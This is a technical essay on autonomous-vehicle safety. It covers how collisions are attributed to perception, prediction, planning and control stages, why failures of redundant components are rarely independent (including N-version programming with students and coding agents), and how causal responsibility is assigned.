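| Stage | What counts as an error | How the check allows for earlier stages |
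|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detected boxes overlap too little with the true boxes | No allowance, because perception comes first |
| Prediction | A predicted position is too far from where the road user actually goes | It shifts the true path by perception's current position error |
| Planning | The planned path touches the predicted path of a detected object | It uses the detected objects and predicted paths, even if they are wrong |
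| Control | The car's next position and speed differ too much from the plan | It compares the car with the plan, even if the plan is bad |

For example, when perception places a cyclist a metre too far left, prediction passes if it forecasts the cyclist's true path shifted a metre to the left. Wang and colleagues assume that the position error hardly changes over the next half second to a second. When perception is jittery, that assumption fails, and the check can attribute perception's error to prediction.

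The perception check is also weaker than it looks. The published formula is

$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{D-d_n}{D} \cdot \text{overlap}_n$$

where *N* is the number of detected objects, *D* the range of perception and $d_n$ the distance to object *n*. An error above 0.5 counts as a failure. Since the sum covers detected objects, a pedestrian whom the detector misses completely does not seem to count. The distance weights also do not add up to one, so a single car that perception locates perfectly at 60% of the range gets an error of 0.6 and fails the check. The software may handle these cases differently from the printed formula.

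Wang and colleagues attribute a collision to a stage only if it was the one stage that erred in the last half second before impact. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 7 metres in that time, much less than it needs to stop. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian for three seconds and detects her 0.4 seconds before impact, when every path the planner can choose leads into her. If perception was accurate enough for the rest of the window, perhaps because the miss didn't count as an error, their check attributes the collision to planning.

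### Collisions without a single responsible stage

In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues applied these checks to collisions found by two existing tools, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, each run for six hours. Both tools search for dangerous traffic situations without examining the car's internal workings.

| Stage that alone erred | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction | 17 | 57 |
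| Planning | 23 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| Several stages, or none | 47 | 190 |
| Total | 98 | 265 |

The row for "several stages, or none" includes every collision that did not meet the single-stage criterion. Wang and colleagues say that several stages had typically erred in these cases, but the row does not separate collisions in which several stages erred from those in which every stage passed. The checks did not single out one stage in 48% of one tool's collisions and 72% of the other's.

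The weakest stage also appears to differ between the two tools' results. Planning accounts for the most single-stage collisions in AVFuzzer's results, while prediction accounts for over three quarters of those in BehAVExplor's. Both tools tested the same driving software, so a developer who used only one of them might have focused on improving the wrong stage.

For the second preliminary study, the team took 100 normal runs and added random noise to one stage's output at a time. They resized or moved perception's boxes by up to 10%, 20% or 50%, and shifted points on the predicted or planned paths by 10 centimetres to a metre. They repeated each experiment three times. On average, the lowest level of noise made 1 to 3% of runs fail, and the middle level at most 17%. The highest level made 19% of runs fail when applied to perception, 31% when applied to planning and 45% when applied to prediction.

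These percentages show how often the car completes a run despite a bad output from one stage. The car still completed 83% of runs with noise of up to half a metre in the predictions, even though the prediction check tolerates only about 10 centimetres. So a developer who knows only that prediction failed its check knows little about whether the car will crash. The percentages don't rank the stages, though, because nobody can say whether a 50% change to a box is a bigger error than a one-metre change to a path.

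The results also varied between repeats. At the highest level of perception noise, 29% of runs failed in one repeat and 9% in another.

### Repairing the collisions

MoDitector searches for collisions that a chosen stage caused alone. It changes the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles, runs the scene, and keeps the changes that increase the chosen stage's errors, reduce those of the other stages and bring the car closer to a collision. On average it found 216.7 single-stage collisions, against 79.0 for the best of the other tools. When Wang and colleagues removed the stage-specific part of the search score, collisions attributed to prediction fell from 75.3 to 33. The tool is useful for finding examples of prediction going wrong, but its totals do not show how common single-stage collisions are, because the search is designed to produce them.

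To verify the attributions, the team reran each collision with the blamed stage's output corrected, a method called ideal substitution. The collision disappeared in 89.2% of the cases attributed to perception, 89.3% of those attributed to prediction, and 100% of those attributed to planning or control.

The corrected output was the true positions for perception and the true future paths for prediction. In about one case in nine, the car still failed when the only stage that had failed its check supplied correct information. Wang and colleagues explain that later stages can make unsafe decisions even when their inputs are correct.

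The perfect scores for planning and control are weaker evidence. There is no single correct plan or steering command, so the team substituted immediate braking, which prevents many collisions whichever stage was at fault. If perception reports a van half a metre to the left of its true position and the car is about to clip it, an emergency stop may well prevent the collision even though the planner made no error. A better test would apply the same braking to the collisions attributed to perception. If that prevented most of them too, the 100% would reflect the general effect of braking more than any fault in the planner.

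### Weighting perception errors by their consequences

Part of the gap between stage scores and crashes comes from what the scores count. Kaul and colleagues point out that a detector loses as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing one 10 metres directly ahead. They measure the difference by how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

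$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v \, t)}$$

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the car's reaction time. At 8 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary car 10 metres ahead requires braking at 4.2 m/s², which is hard. At 50 metres it requires 0.7 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.

Researchers first tried using the planner to measure the consequences of errors. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed running a planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and scoring the detector by how much the plan changed. People comparing detection results for the same scene agreed with this measure more often than with the standard ones. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) instead weighted each error by how sensitive the plan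 was to the road user involved.

A planner-based score for a detector depends on which planner is used. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a missed object behind the car, which makes no difference to a planner that never reverses but can affect one that sometimes does. A supplier who certified a detector with such a score would therefore have to repeat the work for each customer's planner, losing much of the reuse that made separate certification attractive.

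It is also unclear whether these planner-based scores predict crashes better than ordinary ones. Schreier and colleagues put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and compared their test scores with the number of collisions. The ordinary scores had correlations of about 0.90 with collisions, while the two planner-based measures reached 0.77 and 0.65. The best result, 0.955, came from giving nearby objects more weight in average precision. This is the strongest evidence in favour of testing perception separately, which is also much faster. Scoring a detector took four minutes, while driving with it took three days. However, half of the detectors were versions that the team had stopped training halfway, which probably widened the range of quality and made the correlations higher. Using the scores to choose between two good detectors is harder. All 16 detectors were also tested with the same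 planner.

Most newer measures use geometry instead of the planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) compares distances to an object's nearest surface, since that is the part the car would hit. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, check whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object itself. In their earlier simulations, a score that included this test correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score and 0.699 for mAP.

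Liao and colleagues retrained a system that learns perception and planning together, giving more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, its standard perception score on nuScenes fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but its collision rate on the recorded drives also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%, a drop of nearly 30%. A certifier who looked only at the perception score would have preferred the original version, which collided more often.

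None of this is yet enough to certify perception as safe. Kaul and colleagues found that 65 to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error, depending on the detector and the measure. But their method ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on the nuScenes dataset were not in the autonomous car's path. They recommend the method for finding cases to examine more closely, and say explicitly that it is not for certification.

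### Regression tests and known weaknesses

Stage tests are most useful when a developer already knows what to look for. If a developer knows that the detector misses people behind large parcels, they can collect a few hundred such images and test every new version on them before installing it in a car. The result holds for those images regardless of what the planner does.

A stage's own tests are also good at detecting regressions, which are faults that a software update introduces or brings back. Whole-system tests are unreliable for this because the stages run at slightly different moments each time, so the planner receives slightly different messages. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated scene in which Baidu's Apollo sometimes turned left from the wrong lane and hit a waiting vehicle, but avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs with an identical setup. A developer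 who changes the software and then sees one safe run cannot tell whether the change helped.

Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input. Huai and colleagues therefore recorded the messages between stages during whole-system runs, worked out which ones the planner had used for each decision, and turned them into tests for the planner alone. These tests reproduced all 658 collision failures that the whole-system tests had found, gave the same result every time, and took 44 to 78% less time.

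This also removes much of the mismatch between test inputs and pipeline inputs, since the messages come from the running system, but only for situations that have already occurred. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, note that tests of isolated components cannot detect faults that arise from the interaction between them. A recording contains only the interactions of the version that made it. If the developer fixes the planner so that it brakes a second earlier, the car will then be in a different place with a different view of the road, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. The old tests can confirm that the planner no longer makes the decision that led to the crash, but the developer has to run the whole system again to find out whether the car now crashes somewhere else.

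## When failures of different stages are independent

In the MoDitector experiments, when the checks could not attribute a collision to one stage, several stages had typically gone wrong shortly before it. Stages can fail together because a bad output from one upsets the next, or because something outside them, such as heavy rain, makes the task harder for all of them. Premise 3 is that failures of different stages are independent, or that engineers can bound their dependence.

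### Four meanings of "independent"

Multiplying two failure rates is justified only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, object to the "profligate way" in which writers on backup systems use the word "independent". Engineers also use the word for at least three other properties.

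Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part cannot cause another part to fail. For example, a car might have two pedestrian detectors, one using a camera and the other using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the detectors have their own computers and power supplies and exchange no messages, neither can make the other fail, but both can still miss a pedestrian in thick fog.

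Parts are developed separately when different people build them without consulting one another. Two firms that have never been in contact might still train their detectors on the same public recordings, which contain hardly any wheelchair users, and both detectors might then miss a man in a wheelchair.

Assessment by separate people means that the assessors did not build what they assess, or that different assessors examine different parts. Inspectors from two rival firms could each test one of the detectors on a dry track in July without influencing each other, and they would still miss that both detectors fail in snow.

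ISO 26262 defines independence as either the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement or the organisational separation of the people who carry out a task. Readers of a safety case therefore have to check which meaning "independent" has.

### Two parts that each fail once in a hundred

Suppose two parts each fail at 1 in 100 crossings, and both fail together at a proportion *c* of crossings. In a chain such as perception followed by planning, the car needs both parts. Adding the two failure rates counts every double failure twice, so the chain fails at 2% − *c* of crossings. If a camera detector and a lidar detector back each other up, the car needs only one of them, so the pair fails only when both do, at a proportion *c* of crossings.

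| How the failures overlap | Chain that needs both parts | Pair that needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 2% | 0% |
| They are independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| They always coincide | 1% | 1% |

Failures of different parts are usually positively correlated, because conditions that are hard for one part tend to be hard for the others. If two parts that each fail 1% of the time form a chain, an engineer who assumes independence slightly overestimates the chain's failure rate, calculating 1.99% when the true rate is between 1% and 1.99%. If one part is a backup for the other, the same assumption can make the pair's failure rate look 100 times lower than it is.

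### What the separate failure rates guarantee

Developers often have a failure rate for each part and no information about the overlap. The rates alone still set limits. For parts with failure probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$,

$$\max_i p_i \;\leq\; P(\text{at least one fails}) \;\leq\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\leq\; P(\text{all fail}) \;\leq\; \min_i p_i$$

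The sum is the same upper limit as in the calculation from the four premises. A chain fails whenever its worst part does, so its failure rate is at least that part's rate. All the parts fail together no more often than the most reliable part fails. Applying the sum to successes gives a lower limit on the probability that they all fail together. The probability that at least one part works is at most $\sum(1-p_i)$, so the probability that all of them fail is at least $1-\sum(1-p_i) = \sum p_i - (n-1)$. For reliable parts that number is negative, so the limit is zero.

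These are the Fréchet or Bonferroni bounds, which Bensalem and colleagues use for the layers of a language-model agent. If three layers are each safe in 99% of runs, all three are safe in at least 97%. If each is safe in only 60%, the bound guarantees nothing. Bensalem and colleagues also use the chain rule, which multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second layer's rate in runs where the first succeeded, and so on. The result is exact however the failures are related, but testing each layer alone does not provide all the rates it requires.

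For backups, these limits do not guarantee any improvement over the best single part. A majority vote can even be worse than one of its members. Suppose a car uses a majority vote of three detectors that each fail at 1% of crossings. If the failures are independent, at least two detectors fail at about 0.03% of crossings. But if the detectors always fail in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs is equally common, the majority is wrong at 1.5% of crossings.

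### The beta factor

Safety engineers often describe the overlap between two similar parts with a beta factor, β, the fraction of each part's failures that come from a shared cause and affect both parts. They treat the rest as independent, so that

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If each part fails 1% of the time and β is 5%, both parts fail from a shared cause 0.05% of the time and by coincidence 0.009% of the time. Together that is about 0.06%, six times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent.

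As the parts become more reliable, shared failures make up a larger share of the pair's failures. If each part failed once in 1,000 and β stayed at 5%, the pair would fail about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if failures were independent. An engineer would then improve the pair's safety more by removing a shared cause than by buying more reliable parts.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the system. With a β of 5%, the chance that both laser scanners in the robot cell fail within a year rises from 1.7 to about 67 in a million. But the cell's total failure rate rises only from about 60 to 68 FIT, because most of it comes from the controller and the drive, which have no backup.

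β is hard to choose. IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has a checklist that gives credit for measures such as physical separation and different technologies. The resulting value is an informed judgement about hardware and does not cover mistakes that two groups of programmers both make.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A bug will make two computers running the same program fail on the same input, so adding a second computer doesn't protect against it. Advocates of N-version programming proposed having separate teams write the program from one specification, then running all the versions and adopting the majority's answer. Some expected the vote to make up for less reliable versions, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the 1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of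 the A310, and Swedish railways had adopted the idea for signals around Gothenburg.

All of this relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, producing 241 true-or-false results for every input. A program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They estimated that this many inputs corresponded to about 20 years of use.

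Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together in the million inputs. All the faults that Knight and Leveson found in more than one program affected programs from both universities, so any habits shared by students at the same university would not be enough to explain them.

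Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in the students' reasoning. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Their programs used the check differently, so one failed 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

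### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped devise N-version programming and later co-wrote the taxonomy of faults and failures, objected strongly, as did several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process", with a short specification, too little testing and students working alone on a course. In their own six-program experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs. They concluded that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs.

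In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had not reported any test of independence. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for programs to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence.

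The use of students is a limitation, but the critics' experiments used students too. Knight and Leveson speculated that students might even make more varied mistakes than professionals. They had no data on this, although their one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with none.

More testing might not have removed the shared faults either. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggested that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If so, separate assessors may still miss what a system's developers missed.

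In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate. Lyu had been one of the critics.

Knight and Leveson's data show that N-version programming helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently at the published rates, the vote would have failed on about one.

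### The experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They gave the original specification to five agent tools running 23 language models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
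|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' mistakes were more uniform. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by computing the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages and from several vendors' agents made this mistake.

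Voting therefore reduced the average number of failures by a factor of three, compared with a factor of about 17 for the students' programs. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. The reduction is certainly a benefit, but much of it comes from outvoting a few bad programs, including one that failed on more than 10,000 inputs. A program chosen at random had a 56% chance of never failing, and a vote among three had a 68% chance.

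### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors work in complete isolation. They imagined the population of all programs that people might write for a task. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of these that fail on input *x*, in other words the difficulty of *x*. Two programs drawn separately from the population both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, this gives

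$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term, the average failure rate squared, is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case.

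For example, suppose it rains heavily at 5% of crossings. Two separately developed detectors each miss 20% of pedestrians in heavy rain and none otherwise, so each misses 1% overall. In heavy rain their misses are independent, so both miss the same pedestrian 4% of the time. Over all crossings that is 0.2%, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent overall. If one detector misses a pedestrian, it must be raining heavily, so the chance that the other also misses them is 20% instead of 1%.

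Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a voting system needs. If each version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and failures are independent, five versions bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. If difficulty varies modestly between inputs, it takes 17. They assumed that variation because nobody had measured it. They also pointed out that if more than half the population of programs fails on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. At 60%, a vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote of many more is almost always wrong.

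Later experiments fit the idea that difficulty varies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 language models, many of them small or no longer new, wrote for 224 problems. On ordinary test inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed, the figure was 72%. A vote of five programs raised the proportion of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the improvement possible with independent failures. Giving the models different kinds of instructions made almost no difference.

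### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population, and any differences between them arise by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the developers deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both fail becomes

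$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose the camera detector misses pedestrians only at the 5% of crossings with low sun, and the lidar detector only at the 5% with heavy road spray, and each misses 20% of pedestrians in those conditions. If low sun and heavy spray never occur together, the detectors never miss the same person. But if a tenth of the low-sun crossings also have heavy spray, and the detectors' misses are independent at those crossings, both miss the pedestrian at 0.02% of all crossings. That is twice the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all crossings.

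Littlewood and colleagues think deliberate variety is worth having because two methods are unlikely to have exactly the same weaknesses. But they see no way to justify a claim of negative covariance for a real product, since that would require many programs written with each method and a developer usually has only one program per method. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from Knight and Leveson's data and found that it was positive.

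Two programs written with method A may form a better pair than one written with each method if method B has different weaknesses but is much less reliable overall. The models also describe averages, while a certifier has to assess one particular pair and cannot rely on what is true of most pairs. In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote of three programs was usually better than a single program, but some votes of three were worse than some single programs.

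### Cameras, lidar and radar

Using different kinds of sensor is an example of deliberate variety. A lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, where a camera struggles. Radar works well in fog but gives a coarser picture than either. These differences alone don't justify treating a camera system and a lidar-and-radar system as independent and multiplying their failure rates.

Independence would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system's failure rate is no more than one in 10,000. By the same calculation, a rate of one in 100 million would take about 460 million tests. If two systems fail independently and each misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, both will miss the same pedestrian no more than once in 100 million, and each system would need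 only about 46,000 test crossings without a miss.

But the result depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If 1% of each system's misses have a shared cause, both systems miss about one pedestrian in a million, which is 100 times the figure from multiplying their miss rates. A short test will not reveal such a small overlap. Suppose the camera system misses five people during testing and the lidar-and-radar system detects all five. A lidar-and-radar system that missed 20% of the people the camera misses would still detect all five about one time in three.

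The developer can instead run both systems on the same drives and count the people both miss. This measures the overlap directly, and tests in bad weather will find joint misses sooner. But to show that the pair misses no more than one person in 100 million, the developer again needs hundreds of millions of crossings.

The systems can also share weaknesses unrelated to weather. If both use the same map to decide which objects are on the road, and the map omits a new crossing, both may ignore a woman who is using it. Their training data may also come from the same recordings. If the annotators overlooked a man behind a hedge, both detectors learn from the same labelling error. The test will not count their failure to detect him as a miss, because the labels do not include him.

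Littlewood and colleagues make a related point about systems that measure different physical quantities. Using different sensors is a good way to reduce shared physical failures, but the designers of the processing behind those sensors may still make related mistakes, so a claim of low correlation needs its own evidence.

Road conditions are another source of dependence. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) distinguish normal driving from hazardous conditions such as dense traffic or poor weather. Overlooking something in normal conditions usually causes no harm, so perception can fail more often than the car is allowed to crash. Their model assumes every hazard is equally likely to be overlooked, although they acknowledge that the overlooked ones may be a harder category. If rain both creates hazards and hides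 them, perception fails most often when a failure is most dangerous, and its average failure rate understates the risk.

### Dependent-failure analysis under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires engineers to carry out a dependent-failure analysis rather than assume that redundant parts are independent. The analysis starts from the places where the design relies on two parts not failing together, such as the AND gates of a fault tree. For each one, engineers look for causes that could affect both parts and ways one part's failure could spread to the other. They consider shared power supplies, clocks and input signals, mistakes in development, manufacture, installation and repair, and environmental conditions such as heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. If a shared cause is plausible, they change the design or explain why the existing protection is enough.

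How much engineers have to show depends on what the parts do. If software for the radio shares a computer with software for the brakes, freedom from interference is enough. They might show that the radio software cannot overwrite the brake software's memory or use up its processor time. The requirement is stricter if two redundant parts share responsibility for an ASIL D safety goal. Designers may then develop each part to the less demanding ASIL B, but only if they also address common causes that could make both parts fail.

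The analysis consists mainly of engineering judgement, and ISO 26262 does not prescribe a beta factor. This avoids false precision, but a completed analysis gives no estimate of how often both parts will fail.

The analysis also concerns malfunctions. When a camera and a lidar both miss someone in fog, neither has malfunctioned, so their shared weakness is a functional insufficiency and falls under ISO 21448. A carmaker could buy its two detectors from different suppliers, give them separate computers and power, and complete the analysis correctly, but both detectors could still fail to recognise the woman behind the parcel.

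## What it means for one stage to have caused a failure

When failures overlap, an investigator can find two failed stages and one collision, and the stage checks do not show which stage caused the collision.

### Four definitions

| Name | A stage is responsible if |
|---|---|
| First failed check | it is the earliest stage whose output was unacceptable given its input |
| But-for test | correcting this stage alone would have prevented the failure |
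| Enough alone | it made an error that would have caused the failure even if every other stage had been correct |
| Shapley share | its correction makes a difference, averaged over every order in which engineers could correct the stages |

The Shapley share divides responsibility for a failure among the stages, giving each a number rather than a yes or no. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members.

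A stage is "correct" here if it responds properly to the input it receives. Without that condition, the last stage would nearly always count as the cause of the failure, because it could in principle have compensated for any earlier error.

An investigator can look for the first failed check in the original run. The other definitions need reruns. With two stages, perception (*P*) and planning (*L*), there are four versions of the run, depending on which stages the engineer corrects. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the car is safe after she corrects the stages in the set *S*, and 0 if it is not. Perception's Shapley share is then

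$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{P\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{P,L\}) - v(\{L\})\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference that correcting perception makes if she does it first, and the second is the difference it makes if she has already corrected planning.

### Two errors at one crossing

Suppose a planner should stop the car 2 metres short of any pedestrian. At one crossing, perception places a woman 1.5 metres farther away than she is, and the planner wrongly aims to stop only 1 metre short of that position. The car's front bumper ends up half a metre past where she is standing. Correcting either error alone would have prevented the collision.

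In another car, perception places her 3 metres too far away. The planner measures from the rear axle, 3.5 metres behind the bumper, so it aims to stop with the bumper 1.5 metres past her reported position. The car hits her unless the engineer corrects both stages. In a third car, the planner makes the same mistake but perception places her 3 metres too near, so the two errors mostly cancel and the car stops short of her.

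| Stages corrected | Either correction suffices | Only both suffice | Errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 m past her | 4.5 m past her | 1.5 m short |
| Perception | 1 m short | 1.5 m past her | 1.5 m past her |
| Planning | 0.5 m short | 1 m past her | 5 m short |
| Both | 2 m short | 2 m short | 2 m short |

In the first car, correcting either stage's error would have prevented the failure, so both stages pass the but-for test and neither error was enough alone. In the second car, preventing the failure would have required correcting both errors, so neither stage passes the but-for test, even though each error was enough alone. A developer who applied only that test to the second car would conclude that no stage was responsible. The first failed check is perception's in both cars simply because perception comes first.

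The Shapley shares are the same in both cars:

$$\text{either suffices: } \phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$\text{only both suffice: } \phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Planning gets the other half each time, so the shares don't show whether the developer has to make one repair or two. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that distinguishes the two cars. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Each stage scores 1 if correcting either stage would prevent the failure, and ½ if both must be corrected. These scores need not add up to one, so they are less suited to dividing a bill.

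Shapley shares are more informative with three stages. Suppose a car becomes safe once engineers have corrected perception and at least one of prediction and planning. If they correct the stages one at a time, there are six possible orders. Correcting perception is the step that makes the car safe in four of them, correcting prediction in one, and correcting planning in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

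The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, which *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) adopts for dividing blame within a group. The shares must add up to the whole, members who contribute equally must get equal shares, and a member whose contributions grow must not get a smaller share. These conditions are reasonable for fairness, but they don't give the shares a physical meaning. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) cautions that the value of a responsibility measure may mean little in itself, although it can rank causes by importance.

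### Halpern and Pearl's account of causation

Lawyers have long used the but-for test, and philosophers have long known that it fails when two causes are each enough. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, extend it to cover such cases. They describe a situation with variables and equations, so that someone can override one variable and calculate what follows. In their account, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

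- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts changed as well. Those other changes must not prevent the outcome while the event stays as it was.
- The event includes nothing superfluous. Lighting a match can cause a fire, but "lighting a match and sneezing" cannot.

A stage that passes the but-for test meets the middle condition with no other changes. In the car that needs both corrections, perception's error meets the condition once the engineer imagines a correct planner. The collision still happens in that imagined run because perception is still wrong, and correcting perception too would prevent it. The same reasoning applies to planning. In these two-stage examples, an error that was enough alone to cause the failure is a but-for cause in a run where the other stage is correct.

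Halpern and Pearl therefore count both errors as causes in both cars. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match and a forest fire starts. Both matches are causes, whether the fire needed two matches or only one.

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) later tightened the rule so that an investigator may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not imagine them different. Under this rule, each error is still a cause if correcting either one alone would have prevented the failure. If preventing the failure required correcting both, the pair is the cause and each error is only part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one, and judges them by their usefulness.

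The reruns also leave out how the failure came about, which matters to Halpern and Pearl. Suppose perception misses the woman completely, and a bug would have made the planner ignore any pedestrian while the car's light is green. She would be saved only if both stages were corrected. But the planner never received a pedestrian to ignore, so its bug did nothing in this run. Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Only Suzy's throw is a cause, provided the model records whose rock hit and not just who threw. Otherwise the two throws are indistinguishable.

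Halpern and Pearl see this dependence on the model as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the situation better. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, disagree about Suzy and Billy. They argue that if two assassins shoot the same person without knowing of each other, both are responsible, whichever bullet arrives first. A developer also has a practical reason not to dismiss the planner's bug, because the car will hit the next pedestrian whom perception does detect at a green light.

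### Errors that cancel

The third car stops 1.5 metres short of the woman, although both of its stages fail their checks. After the perception supplier corrects its software, the car hits her.

All four definitions assign this collision to planning, the only stage that is still wrong. Yet the developer's records show that only perception has changed, and undoing that change would prevent the collision. Undoing it may be sensible as an emergency measure, but the car would then rely on one error to offset another.

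Engineers can detect the danger by calculating Shapley shares for the corrections before making them. The uncorrected car is safe, so *v*(∅) is 1, and the shares are −½ for perception and +½ for planning. The negative share indicates that correcting perception first will do harm.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) study "self-defeating improvements", in which improving one model makes a later one worse even after engineers retrain the later one. In an example they construct, two models make errors that offset each other, and a third has learned to use this pattern to classify every point correctly. When one of the first two becomes perfect, the third loses information it needed and gets worse.

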